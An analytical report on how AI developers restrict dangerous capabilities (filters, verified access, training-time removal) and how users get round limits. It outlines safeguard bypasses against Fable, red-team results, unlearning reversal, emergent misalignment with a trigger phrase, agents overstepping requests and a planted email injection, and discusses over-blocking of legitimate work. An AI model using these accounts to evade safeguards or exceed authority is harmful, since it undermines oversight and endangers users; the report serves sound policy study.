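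Fable is still a broad configuration by this report's definition, because anyone can use it for almost any other subject. The restricted versions were narrower in one respect, since each group would get only the dangerous subject its work required. The network defenders could use the model's full hacking skills, while Anthropic planned to give selected biologists a version without the biology and chemistry filters but with the cybersecurity filters still on.

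### The June bypass and the export controls

On June 12, three days after the launch, the US government applied export controls to both models. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), officials had learned that researchers at Amazon had found a way past Fable's safeguards. The researchers got the model to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code demonstrating how to exploit one. The order required Anthropic to keep foreign nationals from using the models, even inside the United States. Anthropic could not reliably check nationality in real time, so it cut off access for everyone.

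The government lifted the controls on June 30, and Fable came back on July 1, after 19 days. Some US organisations had regained access to Mythos a few days earlier. During the ban, about 100 cybersecurity leaders called for the government to reverse it. Stan (2026), in *100 cyber experts say Fable 5 ban hurts defenders*, reports their argument that the ban took a tool away from defenders while the Chinese company Zhipu AI filled the gap with its own model.

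The bypass seems to have given an attacker very little. When Anthropic tried the same tasks on other models, several less capable ones could identify the same vulnerabilities. Every model it tested could write the same demonstration, including Claude Haiku 4.5, one of its smallest. Anthropic had an obvious interest in reaching this conclusion. Researchers at the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation also tested the safeguards and, by Anthropic's account, agreed that they were extraordinarily strong, but that judgement was about the filters in general, not this bypass.

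Anthropic nevertheless trained a new classifier, which stops the reported technique in over 99% of cases but also flags more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging. *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails* (Poireault, 2026) presents the extra flagging as a trade-off for the models' return. The 99% figure covers one technique that Anthropic already knew about, so it is weak evidence of how well the classifier will stop new ones.

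A filter that catches more dangerous requests will usually catch more harmless ones too, unless it also gets better at telling them apart. Anthropic sets its classifiers to block some requests that are probably harmless, and calls this a safety margin. Someone who gets slightly past the filter should then get answers only to those requests. Anthropic made the margin much larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier model, and believes the bypasses reported by the end of June reached little beyond it.

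The episode also showed that companies and governments had no agreed way to judge how serious a bypass is. Anthropic has since proposed scoring each bypass on how much it lets an attacker do beyond what existing tools allow, how many kinds of attack it works for, how much effort it takes to use, and how easy it is to find. Going by Anthropic's tests, the Amazon technique would score low on the first criterion. If this scale had existed in June, the government might still have acted, but the two sides could have argued using the same criteria.

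### How the filters became less intrusive

Anthropic has loosened Fable's filters several times since the summer. The figures it has published along the way are easy to confuse, because nearly every one measures something different:

| Date in 2026 | Change | Figure | What it measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 9 | Launch of Fable 5 | Under 5% | Sessions with any fallback, whether or not the request was harmful |
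| June 30 | New cybersecurity classifier | Over 99% | Cases in which it stops one known bypass |
| August 7 | Narrower biology classifier | About 85% fewer | Biology fallbacks in Anthropic's testing |
| September 1 | Fable 5.1 | About 60% fewer | Cybersecurity interventions per session in Claude Code, its coding tool |
| November 9 | Fable 5.2 | About 55% fewer | Blocks in early testing, compared with Fable 5.1 |

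The biology filter had the most room for improvement. Anthropic launched Fable with almost all biology questions blocked because refining the classifier first would have delayed the release by weeks or months. According to Constantin (2026) in *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards*, the over-blocking became a running joke, but it also stopped some users' sessions halfway through a task.

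To fix this, Anthropic rewrote the rules that define which content is dangerous, asked experts to comment on them, and retrained the classifier on new examples. Fable can now explain a patient's laboratory results or help a student with biology homework. It still hands over questions about virology, toxicology and molecular design, now to a newer model, Opus 5. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) says that Fable therefore isn't usable for professional biology research or drug development.

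Much of that research is hard to separate from weapons work. Scientists developed captopril, a drug for high blood pressure, by isolating toxic components of snake venom, and making a live vaccine requires growing the microbe it protects against. A better classifier can recognize that a question about a cholesterol test is harmless, but it can't determine a vaccine researcher's intentions from a question that a weapons maker might ask in the same words.

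Part of the September reduction came from a policy change. Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1* explains that Fable may now look for vulnerabilities in software, but not develop ways to exploit them. The permission covers source code (the text programmers write) but not compiled programs, since attackers are more likely than defenders to lack the source. Some requests that used to be blocked are now allowed, so the 60% reduction doesn't mean the classifier makes 60% fewer mistakes.

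Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 are again one model with two sets of safeguards (Anthropic, *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, 2026). Pogorelec (2026), in *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior*, breaks the 55% drop in blocks down into drops of about 60% for cybersecurity and 40% for biology. If those two subjects made up nearly all the blocks, about three quarters of Fable 5.1's blocks must have been for cybersecurity, since 0.75 × 60% + 0.25 × 40% = 55%. Anthropic says the new safeguards are as robust as the old ones.

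The September figure counts interventions per session in one product, while the November figure covers blocks across three, so multiplying the two reductions doesn't give a reliable total. Two successive cuts of 60% in cybersecurity blocks would leave 16% of the original number, but the true fall since June could be larger or smaller.

### What the filters cost

The rate of under 5% is an average that includes people who never mention security or biology. A security engineer may trigger the filter all day. CSO reported that Rob T. Lee, chief of research at the SANS Institute, a security training organisation, had routine work sent to the weaker model. The work was incident response and forensics, which defenders do after a break-in.

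Most of the flagged sessions were probably harmless, because few people are planning serious attacks. To use invented figures, if one session in 1,000 is dangerous and the filter flags 50, including the dangerous one, then 49 of the 50 are false positives. An organisation can accept that ratio if the dangerous session might have caused enormous harm, but it should know roughly what the ratio is.

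Anthropic's benchmark results give a better idea of the work lost. On Terminal-Bench 4.0, a test of coding agents, Mythos 5.1 scored 60.9% and Fable 5.1 scored 55.8%. The two are the same model, but when a task triggered Fable's safeguards, a weaker model did it instead. Fable completed about 8% fewer tasks than Mythos, although some of that difference could be chance. Ordinary office work would probably lose less, because it rarely looks like hacking.

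At launch, Fable also had safeguards that made it less effective on certain requests about AI development, for example by altering the user's prompt. They gave no notice and used no fallback. Willison (2026), in *10th June 2026*, quotes Anthropic's estimate that they would affect about 0.03% of traffic, and believes these were the first silent interventions the company had announced. Users who don't know that a safeguard has affected their request can't report a false positive or ask another model. This seems hard to justify even at 0.03%, at least for customers who were doing nothing wrong.

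### Whether the filters stop misuse

The filters stop most of the attempts that testers have made. With its classifiers on, Fable 5 made no progress on Anthropic's tests of hacking skill, though nobody was trying to evade the filters in those tests. Outside testers also looked for a universal bypass, a single technique that unlocks a whole class of dangerous behaviour. Participants in a public programme found none in over 1,000 hours, but the UK's AI Security Institute made progress towards one in a short first attempt.

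The tests of Fable 5.1 were more detailed. Trajectory Labs, a testing company, spent about 74 hours and 6,500 requests trying to reproduce attacks on known flaws. It never got a working attack from Fable alone, but in four sessions it got one by combining harmless-looking material from Fable with the critical steps from a less capable model. Gray Swan, another testing company, used an automated attacker to ask Fable 100 harmful questions and 100 ambiguous ones. The attacker obtained useful information on two of the ambiguous questions.

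These testers could change their approach when something failed, but Anthropic hired them, and a criminal group or an intelligence service could spend much longer than 74 hours. Anthropic says that a perfectly robust filter is probably impossible. It aims to make bypasses so slow and difficult that they can be detected before anyone uses them on a large scale.

Even a filter that nobody could get past might prevent little harm. The amount it prevents is roughly *N* × *b* × *d*, where *N* is the number of serious attempts, *b* is the share that the filter blocks, and *d* is the extra damage an attacker could do with Fable's answer compared with the best alternative. *b* can be estimated from red-team tests, but Anthropic has published nothing comparable for *N*, and *d* varies widely. For the Amazon technique, *d* was close to zero if other models could do the same. For biology it may be very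 large, because Anthropic's assessments found that Fable could give someone developing a biological weapon help unavailable elsewhere.

A blocked attacker still gets whatever help the fallback model, Opus 4.8, will give, and may turn to another supplier. Anthropic found that Fable 5.1 performs almost identically to Opus 4.8 on cybersecurity, which is good evidence that the filter removes the additional danger of the stronger model, though the danger that Opus 4.8 already posed remains.

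So the figures for fallbacks and blocks don't measure harm prevented, much as days of extended-spectrum therapy don't measure deaths avoided. A company might get closer to measuring it by following up blocked requests, estimating how many came from people with harmful plans, and checking what those people did next. That would require keeping and reading users' conversations, which many customers would object to.

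### OpenAI's approach: verify the user

OpenAI relied more on checking who was asking. In February 2026 it launched Trusted Access for Cyber, a verified-access programme for people who do security work. *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026) justifies the programme by noting that a request to "find vulnerabilities in my code" could come from a programmer who wants to repair them or from someone preparing a break-in. Knowing who sent the request may show which it is.

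In April, OpenAI added levels to the programme, giving more capable tools to users who passed stricter verification, and released GPT-5.4-Cyber for those at the highest level. Axios' *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users* described this as a shift from restricting what models can do to verifying who may use them. OpenAI planned to admit thousands of individuals and hundreds of security teams, when about 40 organisations had access to Anthropic's Mythos Preview.

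By May there were three levels of access. OpenAI's *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026) shows how they differ when a user asks for help with a publicly known software flaw:

| Level | Intended user | What the model does in OpenAI's examples |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | Anyone | Declines to write an attack, and offers a tool that checks whether a system is affected |
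| GPT-5.5 with Trusted Access | Verified defenders | Writes a demonstration for a test system, but won't run it against a live one |
| GPT-5.5-Cyber | A smaller group doing authorised attack testing, including defenders of critical infrastructure | Also runs the test against a live target |

OpenAI trained the top level mainly to be more permissive than ordinary GPT-5.5, not much more skilled. It recommended the middle level for most security teams. Verified defenders still can't use the middle level to steal passwords, deploy malicious software or attack other people's systems. Like Anthropic's plan for biologists, this gives people more access to the subject they work on while keeping some limits.

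The approval happens once per user, whereas hospital prior approval happens once per prescription. This saves a great deal of time, but nobody reviews an individual request unless monitoring flags it. A verified engineer who turns dishonest, or a criminal who steals the engineer's account, therefore starts with more access than an ordinary criminal would have. To reduce the risk from stolen accounts, OpenAI required individuals with access to its most permissive models to use stronger account security from June 1. Organisations can instead confirm that their login system resists phishing.

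OpenAI's February and May posts don't report how often verified users misuse the model or how often honest applicants are turned away. Without those numbers, it is hard to say whether verification works better than filtering. OpenAI expects to widen access as it becomes more confident about who is using the model, which systems they are targeting and whether they have permission. Permission is the hardest of these to check. Hospital specialists knew which doctors were calling to request approval, but the doctors still often gave them wrong information about the patient.

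The two companies have since become more alike. By September, Anthropic had one verification programme for cybersecurity and another for the life sciences. Both companies now offer a restricted model to everyone and a less restricted one to people they have vetted.

### Fairness and privacy

Any programme of this kind has to turn someone away. Fouad Matin, a cyber researcher at OpenAI, told reporters that no one should be "picking winners and losers" in cybersecurity, arguing for admitting many more defenders than Anthropic had. But OpenAI's programme also picks them, though later and in larger numbers. OpenAI gave its April model first to vetted security vendors, organisations and researchers. A well-known security firm can prove what it does much more easily than a self-taught researcher who looks for flaws in their spare time, or the only IT worker at a small clinic.

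Restricting access by nationality makes this worse. In September, Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 only to a set of US organisations, while it discussed wider access with the US government. A hospital in Kenya or Portugal faces many of the same attackers as one in Ohio. There may be good security reasons to start with organisations a government can check, but this leaves defenders elsewhere without access through no fault of their own.

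The privacy objection is that a company must know more about its users to trust them. With its June launch, Anthropic adopted a rule of keeping all traffic on Fable and Mythos for 30 days, including that of business customers. It wanted the data to detect attacks spread over many requests and to find false positives. It promised not to train models on the data, to log every time a person looked at it, and to delete it after 30 days in almost all cases. Forrester's *How Fable 5 And Mythos 5 Change AI Security, Data Retention* warned that safety monitoring had moved close to "potential government visibility".

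In September, Anthropic responded to customers' complaints by announcing a system in which business customers store the data on cloud infrastructure they control and, by default, do any human review themselves. Eligible customers could use Fable without any data retention until the system was ready. This suggests that the original rule was broader than necessary for large companies, though a customer reviewing its own staff may be slower than an outsider to notice or report misuse.

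### Removing knowledge during training

Filters and user verification do not protect a model once its developer has published the weights. Only limits trained into the weights stay with the model.

The simplest way to limit dangerous subjects in training is to filter the data, removing dangerous documents beforehand so that the model never learns from them. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) tested this with biology. The researchers used a list of technical terms to pick out suspicious documents and a classifier to judge them, then trained models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch on what was left. Filtering added less than 1% to the computation needed for training.

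The filtered models did far worse on questions about dangerous biology and showed no clear loss of unrelated abilities. The researchers then tried to teach the models this knowledge by training them on up to 300 million tokens (word fragments) of text about biological threats. The filtered models resisted this training more than ten times better than models whose developers had tried to suppress the knowledge afterwards. But the filtered models could still use dangerous information supplied in the prompt, so one connected to a search engine may need limits on what it can look up.

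The other method, unlearning, trains a finished model further to damage its knowledge of one subject. In *The WMDP Benchmark* (2024), Li, Pan and colleagues did this by scrambling the model's internal activity on hazardous text while keeping its activity on ordinary text the same. A small model's score on multiple-choice questions about hazardous biology fell from 63.7% to 31.2%, close to the 25% expected from guessing. Its score on a general knowledge test fell by only one point.

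Unlearning is much cheaper than training a new model, but it often hides knowledge instead of removing it. In *An Adversarial Perspective on Machine Unlearning for AI Safety*, Łucki, Wei and colleagues (2024) recovered most of an unlearned model's hazardous abilities with a tiny amount of further training on unrelated text. A low score straight after unlearning is therefore weak evidence that the knowledge is gone. Researchers need to measure how much effort it takes to bring the score back up.

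*Beyond Data Filtering* (Shilov, Cloud and colleagues, 2025) tested a method in between. During training, the method steers what the model learns from dangerous text into one set of parameters, which the developer then deletes. In a small model trained on Wikipedia, restoring the removed biology knowledge took seven times as many training steps as it did after Li and colleagues' unlearning method. This advantage may not hold in a model hundreds or thousands of times larger.

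### Kimi K3.1 Pro

In October 2026 the Chinese company Moonshot removed cyberattack material from the training data for a leading model, Kimi K3.1 Pro. The model's score on a hacking test fell from 90.5% to 81%, according to The Next Web's *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (2026). That was still more than twice the previous Kimi model's score of 33%. Moonshot published the weights on November 4, as Sebastian Raschka notes in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026).

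The most likely reason filtering did so much less here than in *Deep Ignorance* is that hacking depends heavily on general programming skill. A model that has read no guides to breaking into systems can still work out how a program might fail, because finding faults is part of ordinary programming. The biology tests mostly required specialised facts, which a model can't easily infer. This is only a partial explanation, because the two tests of filtering also differ in many other ways and Kimi is a far more capable model.

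If this is right, data filtering is promising for subjects where the danger comes from particular knowledge, but weak where it comes from misuse of a general skill. Filtering out enough training data to make Kimi bad at hacking might also have made it bad at programming, which few customers would want.

### When narrow training changes other behaviour

Training a model to change one behavior also risks changing others. *Emergent Misalignment* (Betley, Tan and colleagues, 2025) trained GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which an assistant answered programming requests with insecure code without mentioning the flaws. On a selected set of open questions unrelated to programming, the trained model gave harmful or hostile answers about 20% of the time, such as saying that AI should enslave humans, while the original GPT-4o gave none.

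The researchers also trained some models on secure code, and others on the same insecure code in conversations where the user requested it for a security class. Neither group showed the effect to a similar degree. The cause was therefore probably training the model to deceive the person it was supposed to help, rather than the narrow subject or the insecure code itself.

This finding is a reason to worry about some specialised models, but it doesn't mean that training a model only on deliveries will make it malicious. The furniture retailer should worry more if it trains on old chats in which staff gave customers false excuses for late sofas. It should also test the model on subjects unrelated to furniture. Those tests could still miss a problem, because Betley and colleagues produced a model that misbehaved only when the prompt contained a particular phrase.

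The damage may be fairly easy to repair once someone finds it. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI restored a model's normal behaviour by training it on a few hundred harmless examples.

### Comparing the three routes

| | Filters | Verified access | Removal in training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robustness | Strong in tests so far, but a new technique can get through | Depends on identity checks and secure accounts | Good for specialised facts in small models, weak for hacking in Kimi |
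| False positives | Many at first, fewer after each revision | Honest people who can't prove who they are or what they do | Everyone with a legitimate need for the removed knowledge |
| Reversibility | The developer can retrain a classifier in weeks | The developer can close an account or admit a new user quickly | The developer has to train the model again, or keep a second version |
| Published weights | No protection | No protection | The only protection that remains |

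For a model that the developer runs itself, filters and verification work best together, because filters alone block too many defenders and verification doesn't protect against the large majority of users, who haven't been vetted. Being able to correct the boundary quickly also matters a great deal, because developers get it wrong at first. Anthropic blocked almost all of biology in June and could correct much of that by August. If it had removed biology from the training data instead, a doctor who wanted help with a laboratory result would have had to wait for a new model.

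The same flexibility means filters depend on the developer's judgement from month to month. A company under commercial pressure can loosen a classifier as easily as improve it, and outsiders would see fewer blocked requests either way. Anthropic's figures would be more convincing if each announcement of fewer blocks included the share of dangerous requests that the old and new filters missed on the same independently run test.

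Removal makes most sense for knowledge that very few people need and that could do catastrophic harm, such as how to make a pathogen more dangerous. It is also the only one of the three methods that a developer can rely on after publishing a model's weights. If removal lowers a skill as little as it did in Kimi, the developer has to decide whether to publish the weights at all, because it can't add protection later.

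## How users and organisations get round AI restrictions

An employee who finds the company's AI tool too limited can usually open another one on a personal phone, and a programmer whose agent keeps asking for permission can tell it to stop asking. Surveys and developers' logs suggest that both are common. Much less is known about how often people refused by one model try another, because suppliers cannot see what users do after they leave.

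### Unapproved AI at work

Some staff use outside AI tools without their employer's approval, a practice often called shadow AI. They are a little like the nurses who borrowed restricted antibiotics from another ward. Both groups want to get their work done, and the people responsible for the rule don't find out.

*Detecting Shadow AI* (Canale and Soulis, 2026) summarises the largest survey, a 2025 study of 48,000 people worldwide. Of the employees surveyed, 58% regularly used AI at work, 44% admitted using it in ways that broke their organisation's policies, and 61% avoided revealing when they had used it. The 44% may include people who used an approved tool for a forbidden purpose, so it doesn't measure how many employees used unapproved tools.

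Surveys of health workers give very different figures, partly because they ask different questions. *General practitioners' adoption of generative artificial intelligence in clinical practice* asked family doctors in Britain about any clinical use. Wolters Kluwer (2026), which sells software to hospitals, commissioned a survey of American health workers about tools their employers hadn't authorised. *Shadow AI goes 'mainstream' in healthcare*, in Becker's Hospital Review, describes a market research survey about generic tools such as ChatGPT and Copilot.

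| Who answered | What the survey counted | Share |
|---|---|---|
| 1,005 British family doctors, January 2025 | Any use of generative AI in clinical practice | 25% |
| Over 500 US health workers, half of them administrators, December 2025 | Use of unauthorised AI tools at work | 17% |
| 136 front-line US health staff | Use of generic AI tools for work in the past month | 58% |

Only the 17% figure directly measures unapproved use. Few of the British doctors were breaking a rule. Although 85% said their employer hadn't encouraged them to use these tools, only 3% said it had prohibited them. Some staff in the market research survey may have been using a version of Copilot that their hospital had bought.

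All three surveys rely on what people were willing to admit. In the Wolters Kluwer survey, 40% of respondents had come across an unauthorised tool at work, more than twice the share who said they had used one. Some of that gap may be due to people concealing their own use, but several people may also have noticed the same colleague using a tool.

The main reason unauthorised users gave was a faster workflow (45%), followed by better functionality (24%). These percentages come from fewer than 100 people. *Shadow AI in Swedish Health Care* (Petersson, Irgang and colleagues, 2026) gives a fuller account, based on written answers from 357 doctors, collected between December 2023 and January 2024. The question was what had mainly influenced their decision to use or not use AI. Some volunteered, without being asked about unauthorised tools, that they were using ChatGPT and similar tools through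 personal accounts on their own devices. They wanted a second opinion on a rare case, help with letters to patients, or a quick way to keep up with research, and they described gaps in the hospital's own systems. Everyone in the sample already used AI, so the study can't be used to estimate how common this was.

Software can detect some of this use. A hospital can see a ward computer connecting to ChatGPT, but not a doctor's phone on a mobile network. Agents that run on a work computer are harder to recognise, because many ordinary programs also contact outside services and run commands. Canale and Soulis built a detector that also checks which service a program connects to, and tested it on 12 artificial agents on one computer. It found every agent in most runs, without flagging harmless programs that behaved the same way. But only about one scan in three caught an agent that ran intermittently.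 The detector scans every hour, so if the scans were independent, it would have about a 96% chance (1 − (2/3)⁸) of catching such an agent at least once in an eight-hour day. Someone who regularly uses an unapproved agent on a company computer is therefore likely to be found, but one short session could easily go unnoticed.

### Bans and better approved tools

Some people use AI at work despite bans, particularly those who depend on it to do their jobs. *"Game Changer" or "Overenthusiastic Drunk Acquaintance"?* (2025) interviewed blind and low-vision software professionals, including eight whose employers didn't allow generative AI. Some admitted using it secretly, and three had used a personal laptop. One participant, who sometimes managed other employees, had "turned a blind eye" to such use. These people had more reason than most to break the rule because they expected to work more slowly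 without AI, and we can't tell from a small interview study how many employees would do the same.

Canale and Soulis also cite a mathematical model in which prohibition left almost as much risk as the baseline policy. The result depends on the model's assumptions about people's behaviour, so it isn't independent evidence that bans fail. A block on the company network probably deters casual users, but those who carry on will use devices the company can't monitor, possibly with the same confidential data.

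The reasons people give suggest that a better approved tool would help, because someone who wants to save time has little reason to go elsewhere if the approved tool is just as fast. But supplying a tool isn't enough. In the global study, 70% of employees who used AI at work used free public tools and 42% used tools from their employer, so at least 12% used both, perhaps because the employer's tool was worse or couldn't do everything they needed.

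None of these studies followed staff before and after their employer introduced a better tool. A hospital could do this fairly cheaply by giving the new tool to a random half of its departments a few months early, then comparing the two groups' connections to outside AI services and their answers to an anonymous survey. The network data would miss personal phones, and the survey would miss people who didn't want to admit using outside services, but both together would be much more informative than either alone.

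A hospital also has to approve tools quickly enough that staff will wait for approval. Rader and Brownstein (2026), in *Shadow AI and the Limits of Institutional Agility*, argue that doctors are adopting AI faster than hospitals can evaluate it, and that hospitals need to move faster and be more open about how they decide. Prescribers at the children's hospital made a similar complaint about antibiotic approval. The delays bothered them more than any loss of autonomy.

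### Approving without reading

Many coding agents ask for the user's approval before they run a command or change a file. This gives little protection if the user always agrees, just as prior approval for antibiotics gives little protection if the specialist accepts the caller's word without opening the chart.

Claude Code users review fewer individual actions as they gain experience. According to Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), people with fewer than 50 sessions turned on full automatic approval in about 20% of sessions, and people with 750 sessions did so in over 40%. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. Anthropic interprets this as a switch from checking each step to watching the work and stepping in when something goes wrong.

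That is plausible, but an interruption may come too late to prevent a deletion. The figures may also overstate how much individuals change. The data cover only people who signed up after September 2025, so anyone who had reached 750 sessions by early 2026 was an unusually heavy user and may have been keener on automation from the start.

Users who leave the requests on nearly always approve them. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) puts the approval rate at 97%, compared with 93% in the company's earlier post, *How we built Claude Code auto mode*. We would expect a high rate if most commands are harmless, so it doesn't prove that users have stopped reading the requests.

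An experiment by the company is better evidence. It hired 1,053 testers for a coding study and, partway through each session, replaced one permission request with a clearly dangerous command. Of the testers, 143 (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests. A classifier that reviews each action in place of the user blocked 89% of the same commands.

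The testers had nothing of their own to lose, so people working on their own code might take more care. The testers who reached the fiftieth request may also have been the ones who clicked through fastest, which would exaggerate the effect of fatigue. Anthropic also published the result to explain why it was making the automatic checker the default. Still, the refusal rate would be worryingly low even if real users refused three times as often.

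University surveys also find that many developers approve actions carelessly, although these too are self-reports from people who chose to take part. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) reports that 64% of the 203 developers surveyed often approved at least one of seven kinds of agent action without close review. 36% often did so for actions that used the internet or a connected tool, and 21% for actions that read passwords or other sensitive files. Developers of safety-critical systems reported doing this more than other developers for six of the seven kinds.

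Knowing about the risks didn't seem to make people more careful. Among developers who had heard of a security or privacy problem involving agents, 70% often approved something without close review, compared with 43% of the rest. The gap remained after Wu and colleagues controlled for how often and how long each person had used agents. In a separate survey of 107 practitioners, 47.7% said they read requests carefully, 20.6% approved them by default, and 33.6% had become less careful over time (Salerno, Gao and colleagues, 2026, *Let the Agent Do It?*).

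People also approve unnecessary actions when there are few requests, so fatigue can't be the whole explanation. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), 113 people from outside the software industry supervised an assistant through a simulated day. The assistant proposed 18 actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had asked for, such as reading private messages. People who had to decide on every action approved 40% of those that went beyond the request.

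Another group first wrote standing rules, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four kinds of action. They chose "ask" for 81% of the rules, then approved 67% of the unrequested actions they were asked about. Some of these actions may have seemed helpful, since everyone in this group who was asked let the assistant ring the airport to confirm a flight. The comparison between the groups is also imperfect, because Yan recruited extra people for the rules group after the initial random assignment. But the results give no reason to think that people who write their own rules will grant narrow permissions.

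Approving an agent's actions without checking them can cause harm. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of problems with agents and files, and found that poor user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80, the user had turned on automatic approval. In 31, the request gave too little information to judge, for example by showing a command but not which files it would change. These counts don't show how often automatic approval goes wrong, because people don't report the sessions in which it works.

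Asking users for approval less often may therefore be safer than asking about every action. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) cites Anthropic's figure that a sandbox cut Claude Code's permission requests by 84%. The agent can work freely inside the sandbox, so the user has fewer requests to decide on and more reason to read each one. An automatic checker can handle many of the remaining requests, but in an earlier test Anthropic's checker missed 17% of 52 real actions that had gone beyond what the user authorised. The company still recommends that people review high-stakes changes themselves.

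Careless approval is much easier to detect in software than in a hospital. A company can record how long each request stayed on the screen, or occasionally insert a harmless test request that anyone who read it would refuse. Few companies seem to keep even basic records. Only 20% of the developers Wu and colleagues surveyed said they logged or audited what their agents did.

### Permissions that nobody withdraws

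A user who is tired of approval requests can often choose "don't ask again", which gives the agent a permission that lasts beyond the task. According to Anthropic, 49.5% of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written a standing rule by June 2026 that let some commands run without approval, and the share was growing by about five percentage points every five weeks. Most of these rules were very broad, with 5% allowing any command and another 43% allowing the agent to run any program in a common language such as Python, which is nearly the same thing. These are the vendor's own figures, but they come from settings files rather than from users' memories.

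The closest hospital counterpart is a course of antibiotics that was approved for a good reason but continues past its agreed end date because nobody made sure it stopped.

*CreepScope* (Yu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) calls this privilege creep, which occurs when an agent keeps a permission after the last step that needed it. Suppose the retailer's agent must look up an order, change the delivery date, and then email the customer, and each step needs a different permission. If the agent holds all three throughout, it has two unnecessary permissions at each step, six in total. If it gains each permission when needed but never loses any, the total is 0 + 1 + 2 = 3. If each permission expires after its step, the total is zero.

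Whether a permission expires matters when something goes wrong late in a task. Yu and colleagues had a small model read, draft, send and archive an email. In the attacked runs, they planted an instruction to send a second email to an outsider after the approved one. The model sent the second email in all nine attacked runs in which it still had permission to send, and in none of the three in which the permission had expired. It completed its legitimate work every time. But this was one simulated task, and the researchers knew in advance what each step required. In practice, an agent may have to go back to an earlier step and request the permission again, and too many such requests would again lead people to approve them carelessly.

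Excess permissions were common long before AI agents. *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (2026) cites a vendor's analysis in which cloud accounts used only 1% of the permissions they held, and a study in which 99.8% of 447,000 automated workflows on GitHub had more access than they needed. Many of the accounts may have been too broad from the start, so these figures are not evidence that permissions grew over time.

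Permission growth is the easiest of these behaviours to detect and correct. Software can compare the agent's permissions with a log of those it has used, and remove any that have been idle for, say, 30 days. Switching a permission off temporarily is less effective. Claude Code's auto mode disables the broadest standing rules while it is on but leaves them in the settings, so they apply again as soon as the user changes mode.

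### Switching to another model

If one model refuses a request, the user can go to another supplier or use an open-weight model (one with published weights). Similarly, doctors at the Queens hospital used more imipenem when cephalosporins became harder to get.

Some malicious users work with several models. Axios' *Foreign adversaries are using multiple AI tools to power hacks* (2025) reports that OpenAI banned a group of accounts whose users had researched phishing automation with ChatGPT and wanted to run it on the Chinese model DeepSeek. OpenAI also confirmed that another group it had disrupted was one Anthropic had flagged. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026) again notes that attackers may use different models at different stages of their work.

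This doesn't show that they switched because of a refusal. A group might choose DeepSeek because it is cheap, or because it can run on the group's own computers. The evidence also comes from suppliers' investigations of the accounts they caught, which may not be typical.

Users have many alternatives to restricted models. *Consiglieres in the Shadow* (2025) counted 11,598 "uncensored" models among more than 700,000 on Hugging Face, a site where developers share models. They averaged 15,461 downloads each. According to *Uncensored Open-weight Models* (2026), originals of this kind have been repackaged 2.4 times on average, so taking down an original would leave copies in circulation.

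Most people who download open models may have no harmful purpose. *Open AI in the Wild* (2026) studied posts in an online community devoted to running these models, and found that members wanted privacy, control over their data and freedom from safety filters they considered paternalistic. They also complained that open models were less capable than commercial ones.

Blocked users who switch to a weaker model can do less harm with it. If a share *s* of blocked users switch, and the substitute is *r* times as useful to them as the original, the restriction still prevents 1 − *sr* of the harm it would have prevented had nobody switched. For example, if 60% switched to a model half as useful (both figures are invented), the restriction would still prevent 1 − 0.6 × 0.5, or 70%, of that harm. None of these studies measured the share of blocked users who switch.

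The value of *r* depends on the task, and is probably rising for some kinds of misuse. *A Multi-Turn Framework for Evaluating AI Misuse in Fraud and Cybercrime Scenarios* (2026) found that models with weaker safeguards gave more help, but that even the most helpful rarely went beyond what someone could find on the internet. One of the most helpful was a Llama model with only 8 billion parameters. Open-weight models have become far more capable since then, and Kimi K3.1 Pro kept most of its hacking skill even after Moonshot filtered its training data.

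Some supposed alternatives still depend on the big suppliers. Infosecurity Magazine's *Nation-State Hackers Embrace Gemini AI for Malicious Campaigns, Google Finds* describes Xanthorox, a criminal toolkit advertised as an independent, self-hosted AI. Google found that it ran on several commercial products, including Gemini, so the suppliers of those products could cut it off.

Switching to another AI model is harder to detect than switching to another drug in a hospital, where pharmacy records show which other drugs doctors are using. An AI supplier sees only that a user has stopped asking. Suppliers can partly make up for this by sharing information. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) reports that the company shared intelligence with authorities and other companies, where appropriate, about operations it had disrupted. But if the user moves to an open-weight model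 on a private computer, no supplier has any record of what happens next.

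## When a narrow default is worth its cost, and how to run one

A narrow default is worth having when the harm it prevents costs more than the work it blocks and the effort of running it. A deployer can put rough figures on all three with a formula for the net benefit per 1,000 tasks:

net benefit = *H* × *L* × *r* × (1 − *w*) × (1 − *d*) − *B* × *c* − *a*

- *H* is the number of harmful events to expect in 1,000 tasks without the limit, and *L* is the average loss from each.
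- *r* is the share of those events that the limit stops.
- *w* is the share of that protection that workarounds undo, and *d* is the share of the remainder that displacement undoes.
- *B* is the number of legitimate tasks that the limit blocks, and *c* is the cost of each.
- *a* is the cost of running the limit, such as reviewers' time.

### Three invented cases

The figures below are all invented. In each case *r* is 0.8, *c* is $15 and *a* is $200.

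| | Customer-service agent | Research assistant, ordinary accidents | Research assistant, rare disaster |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful events, *H* | 0.5 | 0.05 | 0.0005 |
| Loss from each, *L* | $10,000 | $10,000 | $100 million |
| Workarounds, *w* | 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Displacement, *d* | 0 | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| Legitimate tasks blocked, *B* | 20 | 150 | 150 |
| Harm prevented | $3,600 | $168 | $16,800 |
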